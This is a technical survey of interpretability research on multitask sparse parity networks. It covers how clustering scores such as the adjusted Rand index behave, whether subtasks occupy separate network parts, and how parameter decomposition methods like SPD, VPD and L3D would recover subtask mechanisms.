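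A method could fail to separate 450 of the 500 subtasks and still have an adjusted Rand index of 0.96, while a method whose only mistake was to split subtask 1 in two would score 0.72. This is because the index measures agreement about pairs of inputs, and most of the pairs that matter are in subtask 1. The index is therefore very misleading as a measure of how many skills a method found.

Purity does not detect the splits by answer. The average over subtasks detects the 450 missing subtasks but barely changes with the split in subtask 1. It makes sense to report the adjusted Rand index together with the matched share for separate frequency bands, for example subtasks 1 to 10, 11 to 100 and 101 to 500. Results for the rarest band should also include the number of inputs in it, because a subtask with one input can look perfectly recovered by chance.

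A high score on any of these measures would still need the baselines without the control-bit gradients and with an untrained network.

### What would equal frequencies test?

Making the subtasks equally common is the simplest way to give each one equal weight in the score. A sample of 10,000 would then contain about 20 inputs from each of the 500 subtasks. The grouping that gets 50 subtasks right and lumps the other 450 together would have an adjusted Rand index of about 0.001 instead of 0.96. A grouping whose only error was splitting one subtask by answer would have an index of almost exactly 1.

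Training with equal frequencies would also make the subtasks more alike inside the network, because the network would no longer get thousands of times more practice on some than on others. Each subtask would make up 0.2 per cent of the data, about the same share as subtask 40 in the standard task. If QDG found some subtasks and missed others, frequency could not be the reason, and the experimenter could look at other causes, such as how many task bits a subtask shares with its neighbours.

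Equal frequencies would also remove a shortcut. When frequencies follow a power law, the network learns different subtasks at different times, so a method that uses the training history could separate them by timing. Something similar happened with arithmetic in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, where clustering examples by their plain loss curves substantially recovered the position of the digit, probably because the loss on different digits fell in very different ways. QDG has less access to this cue because it uses gradients from a single point in training, but a comparison between methods should account for it.

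But a power law, unlike equal frequencies, tests whether a method can find a rare skill in a sample full of common ones. Spectral clustering may be poor at this. In an idealised similarity table, a subtask's influence on the eigenvectors is proportional to its share of the sample, and subtask 1 has about 630 times the share of subtask 100. A difference among subtask 1's inputs, such as the value of their answer, could therefore be a hundred times weaker than the differences between subtasks and still appear in the eigenvectors before subtask 100 does. QDG would then split the common subtasks and merge the rare ones, which would make the cluster sizes too even, as they were in the parity experiment. It would be easy to check from the cluster memberships whether this was the cause.

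The other question, and the one that interested Michaud and colleagues, is whether cluster sizes can reveal how often skills are needed. This question is meaningful only if some skills are needed more often than others.

The subtask frequencies in the clustered sample don't have to match those used in training. Michaud and colleagues used a power law for both, but one could find out which subtasks the same trained network has learned and draw equally many inputs from each. If it had learned 125 subtasks, a sample of 10,000 would have 80 inputs from each, and the table of similarities would be no larger than before.

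Comparing the two samples would narrow down the cause of a failure. If QDG grouped the balanced sample well and the power-law sample badly, the gradients would contain enough information to separate the subtasks, and the unequal group sizes would explain the failure. If QDG still missed the rare subtasks in the balanced sample, the cause would more likely be how the network computes them. For instance, the network might use some of the same neurons for rare and common subtasks.

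### Have others repeated the experiment?

Nobody seems to have rerun or rescored the parity clustering, although several later papers use the task. Nam and colleagues used it to predict when skills emerge. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) used it to study how the settings of Adam, a common training algorithm, affect scaling-law exponents. Minniti and colleagues developed a new way to recover quanta, based on how much each training update helps each example, but they applied it to a network that turns numerals into English number names. They used parity tasks only to study the order and effects of learning.

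Other papers have scored similar methods against known labels, on quite different data. The best result comes from *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which used training examples written by several "teacher" models. Clustering the gradients of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered which teacher had written each example with an F1 score of 98.7 per cent (F1 combines how many of a group's members a method finds with how many of its picks are right). Gradients can therefore separate known groups very well. But teachers may differ in style throughout a text, while two parity subtasks differ only in which control bit is on and which three task bits matter.

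*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters examples by their attributions, which estimate how much each part of a model contributes to its output. The experiment used three mixtures of 1,000 examples, each combining two language tasks. Every cluster contained examples from only one task, a purity of 1, while random splits of the same data mixed the tasks. This is a good result, but purity would also be 1 if the method had divided a single task into several clusters. With only two tasks in each mixture, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether the method can find hundreds of groups of very unequal size.

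*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorted programming exercises into four clusters by their gradients. People then read 400 of the exercises, decided on the main category in each cluster, and found that 328 (82 per cent) fitted. This is a weaker check than using planted subtasks, where the experimenter fixes the categories in advance, because the readers chose the categories after seeing the clusters and could pick whichever description fitted best.

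*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) comes closest to quantifying the parity similarity table. Its test used eight synthetic tasks, each a weighted sum of the same ten hidden features plus noise, so the weights determined how similar any two tasks were. The similarity of the tasks' gradients had a correlation of 0.63 with this designed similarity. The relationship is clear but far from exact, and it concerns similarities between whole tasks, before any clustering of individual inputs.

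## Does each subtask have its own separate part of the network?

Every input in multitask sparse parity needs exactly one subtask, but a trained network can still use the same neurons for many subtasks. This is a problem for gradient clustering and a bigger one for component recovery, because no method can find a separate part for each subtask if those parts don't exist.

### A network with completely separate parts

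We can build a network by hand in which the subtasks are completely separate. Take one subtask with three task bits, and let s be the number of those bits that are on. Three ReLU units are enough to compute the parity:

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

| s | ReLU(s) | −2·ReLU(s − 1) | 2·ReLU(s − 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
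| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The units also have to switch off when the subtask doesn't apply. Let c be the subtask's control bit. Give it a weight of 3 into each unit, and lower each unit's bias by 3:

ReLU(s + 3c − 3) − 2·ReLU(s + 3c − 4) + 2·ReLU(s + 3c − 5)

When c is 1, the extra terms cancel and the units compute the parity as before. When c is 0, no unit's input can exceed zero because s is at most 3, so all three units output zero.

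A network that sums one such block for each subtask solves the whole task. If we delete one block, the network outputs 0 on every input from that subtask, which is right half the time, and its performance on the other 499 subtasks doesn't change. This network is ideal for testing component recovery because its parts are unambiguous.

### Would it fit?

For 500 subtasks this design needs 1,500 hidden units. The network on which Michaud and colleagues ran QDG had 500.

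A design with fully separate units needs at least three ReLU units per subtask, because two can't compute a three-bit parity. As the sum s of the three bits goes from 0 to 3, the output has to rise, fall and rise again. Two units that depend only on s can't produce this pattern, whatever their weights and biases. Giving the three bits unequal weights doesn't help either. The proof for that case is longer and compares the outputs at opposite corners of each face of the cube formed by the eight possible inputs. A network with 500 hidden units can therefore have fully separate units for at most 166 subtasks.

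A smaller network has to share units among subtasks. The formula above uses ReLU(s) only to add up the three bits, and a network can do that with one unit per task bit. The unit for bit b passes the bit on when the active subtask uses it and outputs zero otherwise. These 100 units replace the 500 copies of ReLU(s). Each subtask keeps its other two units, so the total falls to 1,100. Each bit-passing unit serves 15 subtasks on average, and deleting one damages every subtask that uses its bit.

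Even 1,100 units is more than twice the width of the tested network. If that network learned most of the 500 subtasks, it must have shared units more heavily than this. But it may have learned far fewer, and a low average loss wouldn't rule that out. The 166 most frequent subtasks make up about 96 per cent of the data, so a network with three units for each of them that guessed on the rest would have an average loss of only about 0.04 bits.

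The count also affects the theory of scaling. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum needs the same number of parameters, C, so a network with N parameters can learn about N/C of them. This is exactly right for the separate design, where C is about 1,800. In the shared design, a subtask needs fewer additional parameters if the network already has units for its bits, so the number depends on what else the network has learned. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two designs. The assumption predicts that loss falls with network size as N^−α, but the measured exponent was a little below α when α was small and above it when α was large. They suspect that network size also affects how well training works.

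A typical subtask has at least one task bit in common with about 44 others, so a network has many opportunities to share units between subtasks. It doesn't have to share them, because the three-unit blocks work for any choice of bits. Experiments on trained networks show that subtasks with no task bits in common can also share units.

### Pruning networks trained on a compositional variant

The most direct evidence comes from a variant of the task, *compositional multitask sparse parity* (CMSP), which Michaud and colleagues introduced in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Unlike in the original, subtasks never share task bits, and several control bits can be on at once. When several are on, the answer is the parity of all the selected subtasks' bits together. Suppose three subtasks use bits {1, 4}, {2, 6} and {3, 5}. In the input 110 110101, the control bits select the first two subtasks. Their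 four bits are all 1, so the answer is 0. Michaud and colleagues call an input *atomic* if one control bit is on and *composite* if several are.

The pruning study used six subtasks of three bits each, with 18 task bits in all. The training data contained atomic inputs for every subtask and two kinds of composite input, which we call A and B. Composite A combined three of the subtasks, and composite B combined the other three. Each composite is therefore a parity of nine bits, and the two share no task bits or control bits.

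Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers until the networks had learned the data. The connections were dense, with no obvious structure, and the researchers then tried to remove composite B while keeping composite A. To test each hidden neuron, they deleted its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights and measured the change in loss on composite A over 2,000 samples. They then removed neurons in order, starting with those whose deletion had changed the loss least.

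If composite A had its own neurons, this procedure would remove composite B's neurons first and leave A unharmed. Instead, accuracy on A tended to fall quickly. The researchers therefore trained the pruned network for 1,000 more steps on composite A alone. Networks learn composites very slowly without practice on the atomic subtasks, so 1,000 steps is too few to learn A from scratch. Any recovery thus suggests that part of the original mechanism survived the pruning.

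When networks were pruned as far as possible while composite A could still recover to 98 per cent accuracy, composite B could also recover to some extent in many of them. The two composites were entangled in these networks, because the neurons needed for A also preserved some of B. Scores for single neurons also showed that some neurons mattered for most of the subtasks, including subtasks from both composites. A and B have no input bits in common, so overlap between the subtasks can't explain the entanglement.

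The amount of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with five seeds at each of five widths. In some networks, pruning for composite A permanently removed B, while in others B partly survived. So two networks trained on the same task can differ in whether their skills have separate parts, and a method that finds separate components in one may correctly find none in the other.

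The result could overstate the entanglement, because the pruning method is simple. It scores neurons one at a time, so if two neurons do the same job, each looks unimportant on its own, even though removing both does serious damage. A neuron that always gives the same non-zero output on composite A works like a bias, so deleting it shifts the network's answers even if the neuron computes nothing about A. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might separate the skills better.

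### Making the parts separate

They also tried to make the network easier to divide. They trained it for another 10,000 steps on composite A with a *group lasso* penalty, which adds the following term to the loss:

λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Here each group g contains all the weights of one neuron, θᵢ is a single weight, and λ was 0.001. The square root is the length of a neuron's weight vector. Shrinking that length from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as shrinking it from 1.1 to 1, so the penalty keeps pushing a weak neuron's weights toward zero until they reach it. A penalty on squared weights would push less and less as the weights shrank.

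After this training, the network was sparsely connected. Michaud and colleagues could prune it further without losing composite A, and they could not recover composite B at any level of pruning.

This is a good result for anyone who wants a narrow network, but it is weaker evidence about how the original network was organised. The extra training used only composite A, so it did not reward keeping B, and the penalty encouraged removing it. The training may therefore have created the separation.

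Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, applied a similar penalty while training a network on all its tasks. The network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. Its tasks were five functions of two input numbers, a and b, such as ab and a(a + b), rather than sparse parities, and each task had its own outputs. To find the weights that mattered for a task, they silenced each weight separately and selected the quarter with the largest effects. Then they kept only those weights and tested the network on all five tasks.

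Without a penalty, the weights selected for a task only partly preserved it. With a strong enough penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a much smaller set preserved the task almost fully and did worse on the other tasks. The deepest layer became the most specialised, with its median rising from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with it, on a score that is higher when each weight's influence is concentrated on one task. Weights close to the input were still shared more between tasks. A penalty on squared weights worked much less well. The training objective can therefore affect whether a network has separate parts, even when the tasks stay the same.

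Both studies used labels. Michaud and colleagues scored neurons on inputs they knew belonged to composite A, and Shi and colleagues built a separate set of weights for each known task. Both therefore tested localisation, or whether a known skill sits in a limited part of the network. Unsupervised methods are harder because they have to find the skills and the corresponding parts of the network together.

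### What a removal test can miss

Neuroscientists test whether two functions rely on separate brain regions by looking for a *double dissociation*. Damage to one region impairs the first function and spares the second, and damage to another region does the reverse. The equivalent in a network would be one part whose removal harms only subtask 2 and another whose removal harms only subtask 3.

A network can pass this test and still share neurons. In the hand-built network from the introduction to the task, one front neuron passes on bit 2 for both subtask 2 and subtask 3, and each subtask also has two neurons of its own. If we delete subtask 2's own two neurons, the output on subtask 2 becomes bit 2, which matches the correct answer half the time, and subtask 3 is unharmed. If we delete subtask 3's own two neurons instead, only subtask 3 is harmed. This is a perfect double dissociation, even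 though both subtasks depend on the same front neuron.

A different test is to keep one part and remove everything else. If we keep only subtask 2's own two neurons, the network gets a quarter of that subtask's inputs wrong. It gets them all right only if we also keep the shared neuron. An experimenter should run both tests and report how much the parts overlap. Otherwise, two subtasks could each appear to have a complete part of their own when those parts share neurons.

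The answer also depends on what the experimenter counts as a part. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate parts among neurons and among directions in the space of neuron activities. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so two skills can use different directions even if both involve every neuron.

One study examined recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks, it scored how well removing each part of the network harmed that part's own task and spared the other. In a network with tanh units, which have a smooth, S-shaped response, dividing up the neurons gave a score of 0.00. Allowing any rotation of the activity space raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear change of coordinates raised it to 0.47. A network with softplus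 units, a smooth relative of ReLU, scored 0.59 from dividing up the neurons alone.

The tanh network had separable parts that could not be found by dividing up its neurons. Something similar could be true of the entangled CMSP networks, since Michaud and colleagues pruned only whole neurons. However, searching over more kinds of part makes it easier to find a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues reduced this risk by testing the removals on new data. But they used task labels in their search and separated only two tasks at a time, and separating hundreds of subtasks at once would be much harder.

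### Competition during training

Subtasks can also interfere with one another while the network learns them. The original quantization theory treats quanta as independent, which Michaud and colleagues list among its limitations. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a simple case where this assumption fails. A network with one hidden layer learned two independent sparse parities, one ten times as frequent as the other. If the tasks didn't interact, we might expect the rarer one to take about ten times as long, but it took only about twice as long. Its rapid progress began when the network had nearly finished learning the common task.

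The paper explains this with a *Resource model*, in which tasks compete for a limited capacity to learn. If task i has frequency pᵢ and uᵢ is the fraction of it still to learn, its share of the capacity is

pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where N₀ stands for wasted capacity. At the beginning, the common tasks take nearly everything. As the network masters them, their uⱼ falls towards zero and the rarer tasks get a larger share. In the extreme case, the *Domino model*, the network learns one task at a time, and each takes equally long.

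The independent and Domino models both predict that the loss on multitask sparse parity falls as a power of the number of training steps, but they predict different exponents. The exponent is α/(α + 1) if the skills are independent and α if the network learns them one at a time. For α = 0.4, these are about 0.29 and 0.40. *Physics of Skill Learning* ran experiments with the standard 500 subtasks and four settings of the Adam optimizer. In the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to fall between the two predictions, and neither model fitted exactly. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues had measured about 0.45 at α = 0.4, which is above both. The evidence counts against full independence but doesn't establish the Domino model.

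Competition between subtasks is some evidence that they share weights, at least during training. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so a common task shouldn't slow down a rare one if the two use different weights. *Physics of Skill Learning* illustrates this in a small example with four loss terms of very unequal importance, trained with SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The four terms fell at the same pace when each depended on its own parameter, but one after another when every parameter affected all of them.

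In a parity network, each control bit has its own weights, but subtasks that use the same task bit can all change that bit's weights. Early in training, before the hidden units have specialised, many subtasks probably change the same weights. The finished network could still have a separate part for each subtask, so finding out requires examining the weights, not just measuring a scaling exponent.

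Competition between tasks can also determine whether a rare skill gets any part of the network. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks on mixtures of 32 regression tasks. The tasks were built with perpendicular features, so they had nothing in common. When the rare task appeared once every 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned a little of it each time and then lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Wider networks kept more of it between appearances and gradually built it up. If parity networks behave similarly, a narrow one may have no lasting part for a rare subtask even though its neurons could have computed that parity.

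### What is the right answer for component recovery?

The dataset contains the correct answer for grouping recovery, but the answer for component recovery depends on the particular trained network, and the experimenter has to supply it.

A dataset with more structure wouldn't remove this problem. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchical variant in which some answers ("children") build on other answers ("parents"). The networks learned the parents first when children and parents were almost equally frequent, but with the same functions and children five times as frequent, they learned most of the children first. This suggests they had found a more direct route to the children. Minniti and colleagues inferred the routes from the order of learning and the loss curves, so this is only indirect evidence about the weights.

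One way to get a reliable answer is to set the weights by hand. In the 1,500-unit network, the right answer is 500 blocks of three units. In the 1,100-unit network, a sensible answer has 600 parts: 100 single units that pass bits along and 500 pairs of units, with each pair serving one subtask. A method that found all 600 would be correct but would lose points if it were scored on finding one component per subtask. Testing a method on both networks would show whether it can tell separate mechanisms from shared ones, but not how well it handles the messier weights that training produces.

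Before running the unsupervised method on a trained network, the experimenter has to use the labels to work out what the method should find. They would first identify which subtasks the network has learned, then choose the kind of part to look for (neurons, weights or directions) and measure how removing or keeping each part affects every learned subtask. If the parts turn out to be separate, one component per subtask is a fair target. If they are shared, the answer has to include the shared parts, and a method that reports 500 separate components is wrong. If the labelled search finds no clear parts, the result is harder to interpret, because a better search might have found some. Because entanglement varied so much between seeds in CMSP, the experimenter would have to repeat this for each trained network. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, and these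 also need to be checked against what that network does.

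## Can decomposing weights or activations give one component per subtask?

Nobody seems to have published a parameter decomposition of a network trained on multitask sparse parity. Several methods have recovered the planted mechanisms of other toy models, sometimes almost perfectly, and we can work out what they should return on a hand-built parity network. The evidence on activations is slightly more direct, because one paper trained sparse autoencoders on parity networks, though it used them to count features rather than to match features to subtasks.

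### Components that add up to the network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD trains a fixed number of components, each the same shape as the network's full set of weights, to be faithful, minimal and simple.

Faithful components add up to the original weights, so APD penalises the squared difference between their sum and those weights. Minimality means each input needs only a few components. To encourage this, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k components with the largest contributions, and runs the network using only their sum as its weights. It then penalises any difference from the original output.

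Without the simplicity requirement, one component containing all the weights would perfectly meet APD's other requirements. APD therefore penalises components whose weight matrices have high rank. A rank-one matrix computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and passes it to the next layer's units in fixed proportions, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices. Rank takes only whole-number values, so APD instead uses a smoother penalty on the matrix's singular values.

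Braun and colleagues first tested APD on a small network that compresses five inputs, few of them on at once, into two hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. An input's weights matter only when that input is on, so the correct decomposition has five components, one for each input's column of weights. Ordinary matrix factorisation could return at most two, because the matrix has rank two. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns. In a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden units, the average was 0.996. The components were somewhat too small, at about 89 per cent of the correct length in the first network and 94 per cent in the second.

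In another test, closer to a crowded parity network, a network with 50 neurons learned to approximate 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x) for a different input. Dividing the 50 neurons can't give 100 separate parts, but APD divided the weights into components that each computed one function, using the same neurons as the original network. When the researchers removed half the components at random, the output barely changed if the components for the current inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply if they were removed. Some components also carried part of another function, especially in a version with 25 neurons in each of two layers.

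The result suggests that shared neurons don't rule out one component per subtask. But each function in this toy model has its own input, whereas the parity subtasks share the same 100 task bits and depend on a control bit to select the right three.

### Testing parts by weakening them

APD takes a lot of compute and memory because every component is as large as the network. It is also very sensitive to k, the number of components it uses for each input. For multitask sparse parity we could guess k, since each input needs one subtask, but for most networks we couldn't. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a method that avoids both problems.

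Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, possibly more of them than the matrix's rank. For each part, a tiny network predicts its *causal importance* g on the current input. A part with g = 1 has to stay intact, while the decomposed network should work equally well with or without a part whose g is 0.

SPD tests these predictions by multiplying every part by a random number between g and 1. It penalises both changes in the output and high values of g. The penalty on g discourages the importance network from predicting 1 for every part, which would prevent any change in the output. If it predicts 0 for a part the original network needs, the random weakening damages the output. Another loss trains the parts to add up to the original weights, as in APD.

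On the same five-input and 40-input networks, the average cosine similarity was 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1 per cent of the correct ones. Bushnaq and colleagues then added a layer that copies the hidden units, so its weights form an identity matrix. In the small version, the correct decomposition has five parts for the inputs and two for the copying layer, and almost every input needs both copying parts. SPD had 20 parts available for the input weights alone, but all parts except these seven ended up negligibly small. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model.

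SPD also separated the 100 functions in the 50-neuron network's input weights. APD had split the output weights into roughly one component per function, but SPD split them into 50 rank-one parts that tended to be active together whatever the input. SPD's result suggests one large mechanism that every function uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think this result is correct and that APD was run with a poor value of k. This is plausible, but they had been unsure of the correct answer before running SPD, so this part of the experiment is a weaker test of recovery.

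SPD still needs some tuning. When the penalty on importance was too low, a single function activated many input parts. When the penalty was too high, SPD split the shared output mechanism into about one part per function, and the reconstruction got worse. SPD also worked on a network with 51 neurons in three layers, a depth APD had struggled with, but the results for two and three layers depended on the random seed.

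### What should SPD return on a parity network?

The 1,500-unit parity network, which has a separate block of three units for each subtask, is a useful test case. The calculations here follow from the methods' definitions and are not published results.

All three units in a block receive the same sum, s + 3c, where s is the number of the subtask's task bits that are on and c is its control bit. The units differ only in their biases, which SPD does not decompose. A block's input weights therefore form a single rank-one part, even though computing the parity requires three units.

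To see when the network needs this part, suppose the control bit is on and we multiply the part by m:

| Task bits on | Correct output | Output at m = 1 | Output at m = 0.8 | Output at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

With two task bits on, removing the part completely leaves the output correct, because a block that is off also outputs 0. A method that tried only full removal could therefore conclude that the network doesn't use the part on these inputs. Weakening the part to 0.8 changes the output from 0 to 1, so SPD's random masks would show that the network does use it.

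When no task bits are on, the network doesn't need the part at any strength, so the part's ideal importance is 1 on seven-eighths of the subtask's inputs and 0 on all other inputs. SPD's importance network could learn this rule because the part's sum is above 3 exactly when the network needs the part. When the control bit is off, the sum is at most 3 and the block stays inactive however much we weaken the part.

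So SPD should find 500 input parts in this network, one per subtask. It may not separate the output weights by subtask, because they form a single row of 1,500 numbers, which has rank one. SPD could split the row into 500 parts or keep it as one part that serves every subtask. In both cases an input needs at most one output part, so the importance penalty is the same and doesn't favor the split.

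Trained networks probably won't be this tidy. Three units that compute a parity could read three different weighted sums. Their input weights would then have rank three, and SPD would need three parts for one subtask. If every input from the subtask needs all three parts, only the sum of the parts has a definite meaning. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that the individual parts of such a mechanism are arbitrary and can differ between runs of the decomposition. Scoring the three parts separately against the subtask would therefore make little sense.

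If the network shares units between subtasks, as the 1,100-unit design does, a correct set of 500 components may not exist, and SPD should also return the shared parts.

### An adversary and a language model

The output weights are one example of a more general problem, where several mechanisms add up to a matrix that still has rank one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where some parts of their decompositions seemed to do two unrelated jobs. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a penalty on parts that the network needs often.

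The new penalty multiplies each part's total importance by the logarithm of one plus that total. Suppose a batch has 20,000 parity inputs and each needs its subtask's output weights. If one output part served all of them, the penalty would be log₂(20,001), or about 14.3, per input. With 500 separate parts and the standard power law, it would average about 9.7. Unlike SPD, VPD therefore favors dividing the output weights by subtask.

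VPD also uses adversarial masks alongside the random ones. It searches for the combination of weakened parts that does the most damage, weakening each part only as far as its predicted importance allows. Random masks might miss this combination. The method also has to handle parts that cancel each other out on some input. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so neither is safe to ignore.

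The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each position in a text.

The original model's loss on held-out text was 2.71. Running all the parts at full strength gave 2.72, and random weakening gave 2.84. The increase to 2.84 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached that loss after about 27 per cent of its training compute.

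Resistance to the adversary was limited. The average KL divergence between the weakened model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 search steps, but 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts clearly have a large effect on the model's predictions.

They also varied the number of available parts from half to four times the main setting. The number in use, meaning parts that activate at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which learn sparse features to imitate a layer, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. QDG requires the experimenter to guess how many subtasks the network has learned, but VPD wouldn't if its count were as stable on parity. Nobody knows the correct number of mechanisms in the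 language model, however, so the stable count there could still be wrong.

### Grouping the rank-one parts

Each subtask in the hand-built network has an input part and an output part, and a trained network may use more per subtask. The experimenter must therefore group the parts before counting components. Grouping was easy in SPD's toy models because the researchers knew which parts belonged together. VPD includes a clustering method, but its developers rarely used it in their analyses because the parts were usually interpretable on their own.

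The obvious approach is to group parts that the network needs on the same inputs. This suits multitask sparse parity very well because only one control bit is on at a time. In a network with a separate block for each subtask, parts from different subtasks are therefore never active together.

Rare subtasks are less of a problem for co-activation grouping than for QDG, whose similarity table becomes too large when the sample has to include enough of them. Co-activation grouping only compares parts with each other, so with 1,000 parts its table would have a million entries regardless of sample size.

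The best evidence on grouping comes from Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal, undated write-up hosted by Goodfire, the company where several of the VPD researchers work. Mayner took 20 existing decompositions of toy models, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD. These models belong to the same family as the 50-neuron network and are unrelated to parity. The experiment changed only the measure of similarity between the parts.

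With the correct number of groups, co-activation had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99. Mayner had predicted that *Fisher cosine*, a gradient-based measure that compares how changes to the parts affect the output, would do best, but it averaged −0.01, which is no better than chance. K-FAC, a more elaborate gradient-based measure, scored 0.25 overall but 0.80 on the VPD models.

The co-activation score depended somewhat on how the experiment defined "active". Using the importance values directly gave 0.99. Counting a part as active when its importance exceeded 0.1 gave 0.98, but a threshold of 0.01 lowered the score to 0.76.

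Co-activation failed in one setting, scoring about zero on 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, while Fisher cosine reached 0.36. Mayner warns against reading this as a general advantage for Fisher cosine, because the importance values in that benchmark carried no useful signal. If a grouping failed on a parity network, the cause could similarly be the importance values rather than the clustering.

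The write-up also covers the 67-million-parameter language model, which has no known groups to compare the clusters with. The test measured how much the model's predictions worsened when it ran on a limited number of its clusters. They worsened less with co-activation clusters than with clusters from K-FAC or another gradient-based measure. The co-activation clusters were also more necessary for closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns, but they caused more disruption to unrelated text.

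### When one mechanism hides another

A decomposition can reproduce every output and still miss part of the network. If two mechanisms can each do the same job alone, the penalty on importance favours using one and ignoring the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey investigated this in July 2026, in an appendix they describe as preliminary.

One toy model copies a number from one position to another. During training, its two attention layers were randomly switched off, with at least one always left on, so both layers learned to do the copying. The decomposition missed many of the attention parts. This was detected by removing each part twice, once from the full model and once from a reduced model containing only the parts the decomposition had marked as active. If removal does much more damage in the reduced model, something the decomposition missed is probably doing the same job in the full model.

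The same test suggested that a decomposition of how a language model handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, also missed some redundant mechanisms. But a decomposition of how a larger model completes two lines of Python seemed to capture everything relevant. The test only works for a small fraction of parts, so it can't be used to estimate how often decompositions miss such mechanisms.

These experiments used *targeted* decomposition, a version of VPD that explains only a chosen set of inputs and puts all other weights into one catch-all component. This may make the problem worse, because the duplicate mechanism ends up in the catch-all. But ordinary decompositions have the same penalty, and Vigouroux and Sharkey say nobody has yet addressed the problem there either.

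A decomposition could easily miss a duplicate mechanism in a parity network trained to predict probabilities. Suppose the network has two copies of a subtask's mechanism, and each adds 5 to the output when the answer is 1. The output is then 10, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 99.995 per cent. With only one copy, the output is 5 and the probability is still 99.3 per cent. Leaving out one copy would therefore cause very little error in a decomposition that compares probabilities, but a large error in one that compares raw outputs, because the output falls by half.

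Because the subtasks are planted, the experimenter can easily check whether a proposed component is complete by subtracting it from the full network and measuring the skill strength again. If the network still computes the parity, the component is incomplete, even if it reproduced the original outputs well.

Targeted decomposition could also help build the answer key. On the 50-neuron toy model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the 100 functions and recovered exactly three mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of the 2,500 needed for the full decomposition. One could likewise target the inputs of a single parity subtask, but this would use the labels, so it would test localisation rather than unsupervised discovery. The choice of inputs also affects the result, because the method may merge two parts that always act together in constant proportions on those inputs.

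### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

L3D, the method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), starts from gradients, as QDG does, but looks for directions in weight space instead of sorting inputs into clusters. Each of these directions, called *subnetworks*, can span several layers, so L3D doesn't need a separate step to join parts from different layers.

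For each input, L3D uses the network's output for another, randomly chosen input as a reference. It computes the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to the weights. It then converts the gradient into coefficients, one per subnetwork, keeps the largest 10 per cent of the coefficients in the batch, and tries to rebuild the gradient from them. Training adjusts the subnetworks to make the rebuilt gradients as accurate as possible. The subnetworks don't have to add up to the original weights.

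L3D identified the planted mechanisms in four toy models, none of them a parity network. In a network with five inputs and two hidden units, it found one subnetwork per input and rebuilt the gradients with an error of 19 per cent. The error was 6.4 per cent for a network that computed weighted sums of ten inputs, where the mechanisms share weights. In another model, 30 inputs switched on and off in six groups of five, and L3D found the groups even though it had eight subnetworks available.

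The hardest model used four hidden layers to square five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but the error was 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they kept only 10 per cent of the coefficients, which with five subnetworks allows an average of half a subnetwork per example. They also split one attention block of a small story-writing language model into 100 subnetworks. Most of these looked interpretable, although the error was 40 per cent.

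On a parity network, L3D would have an advantage over QDG because its coefficients can be negative, so two inputs whose gradients point in opposite directions because their answers differ can still use the same subnetwork. It should also be better than VPD at detecting duplicate mechanisms. If two copies both feed the output, changing either one changes the output, so both appear in the gradient.

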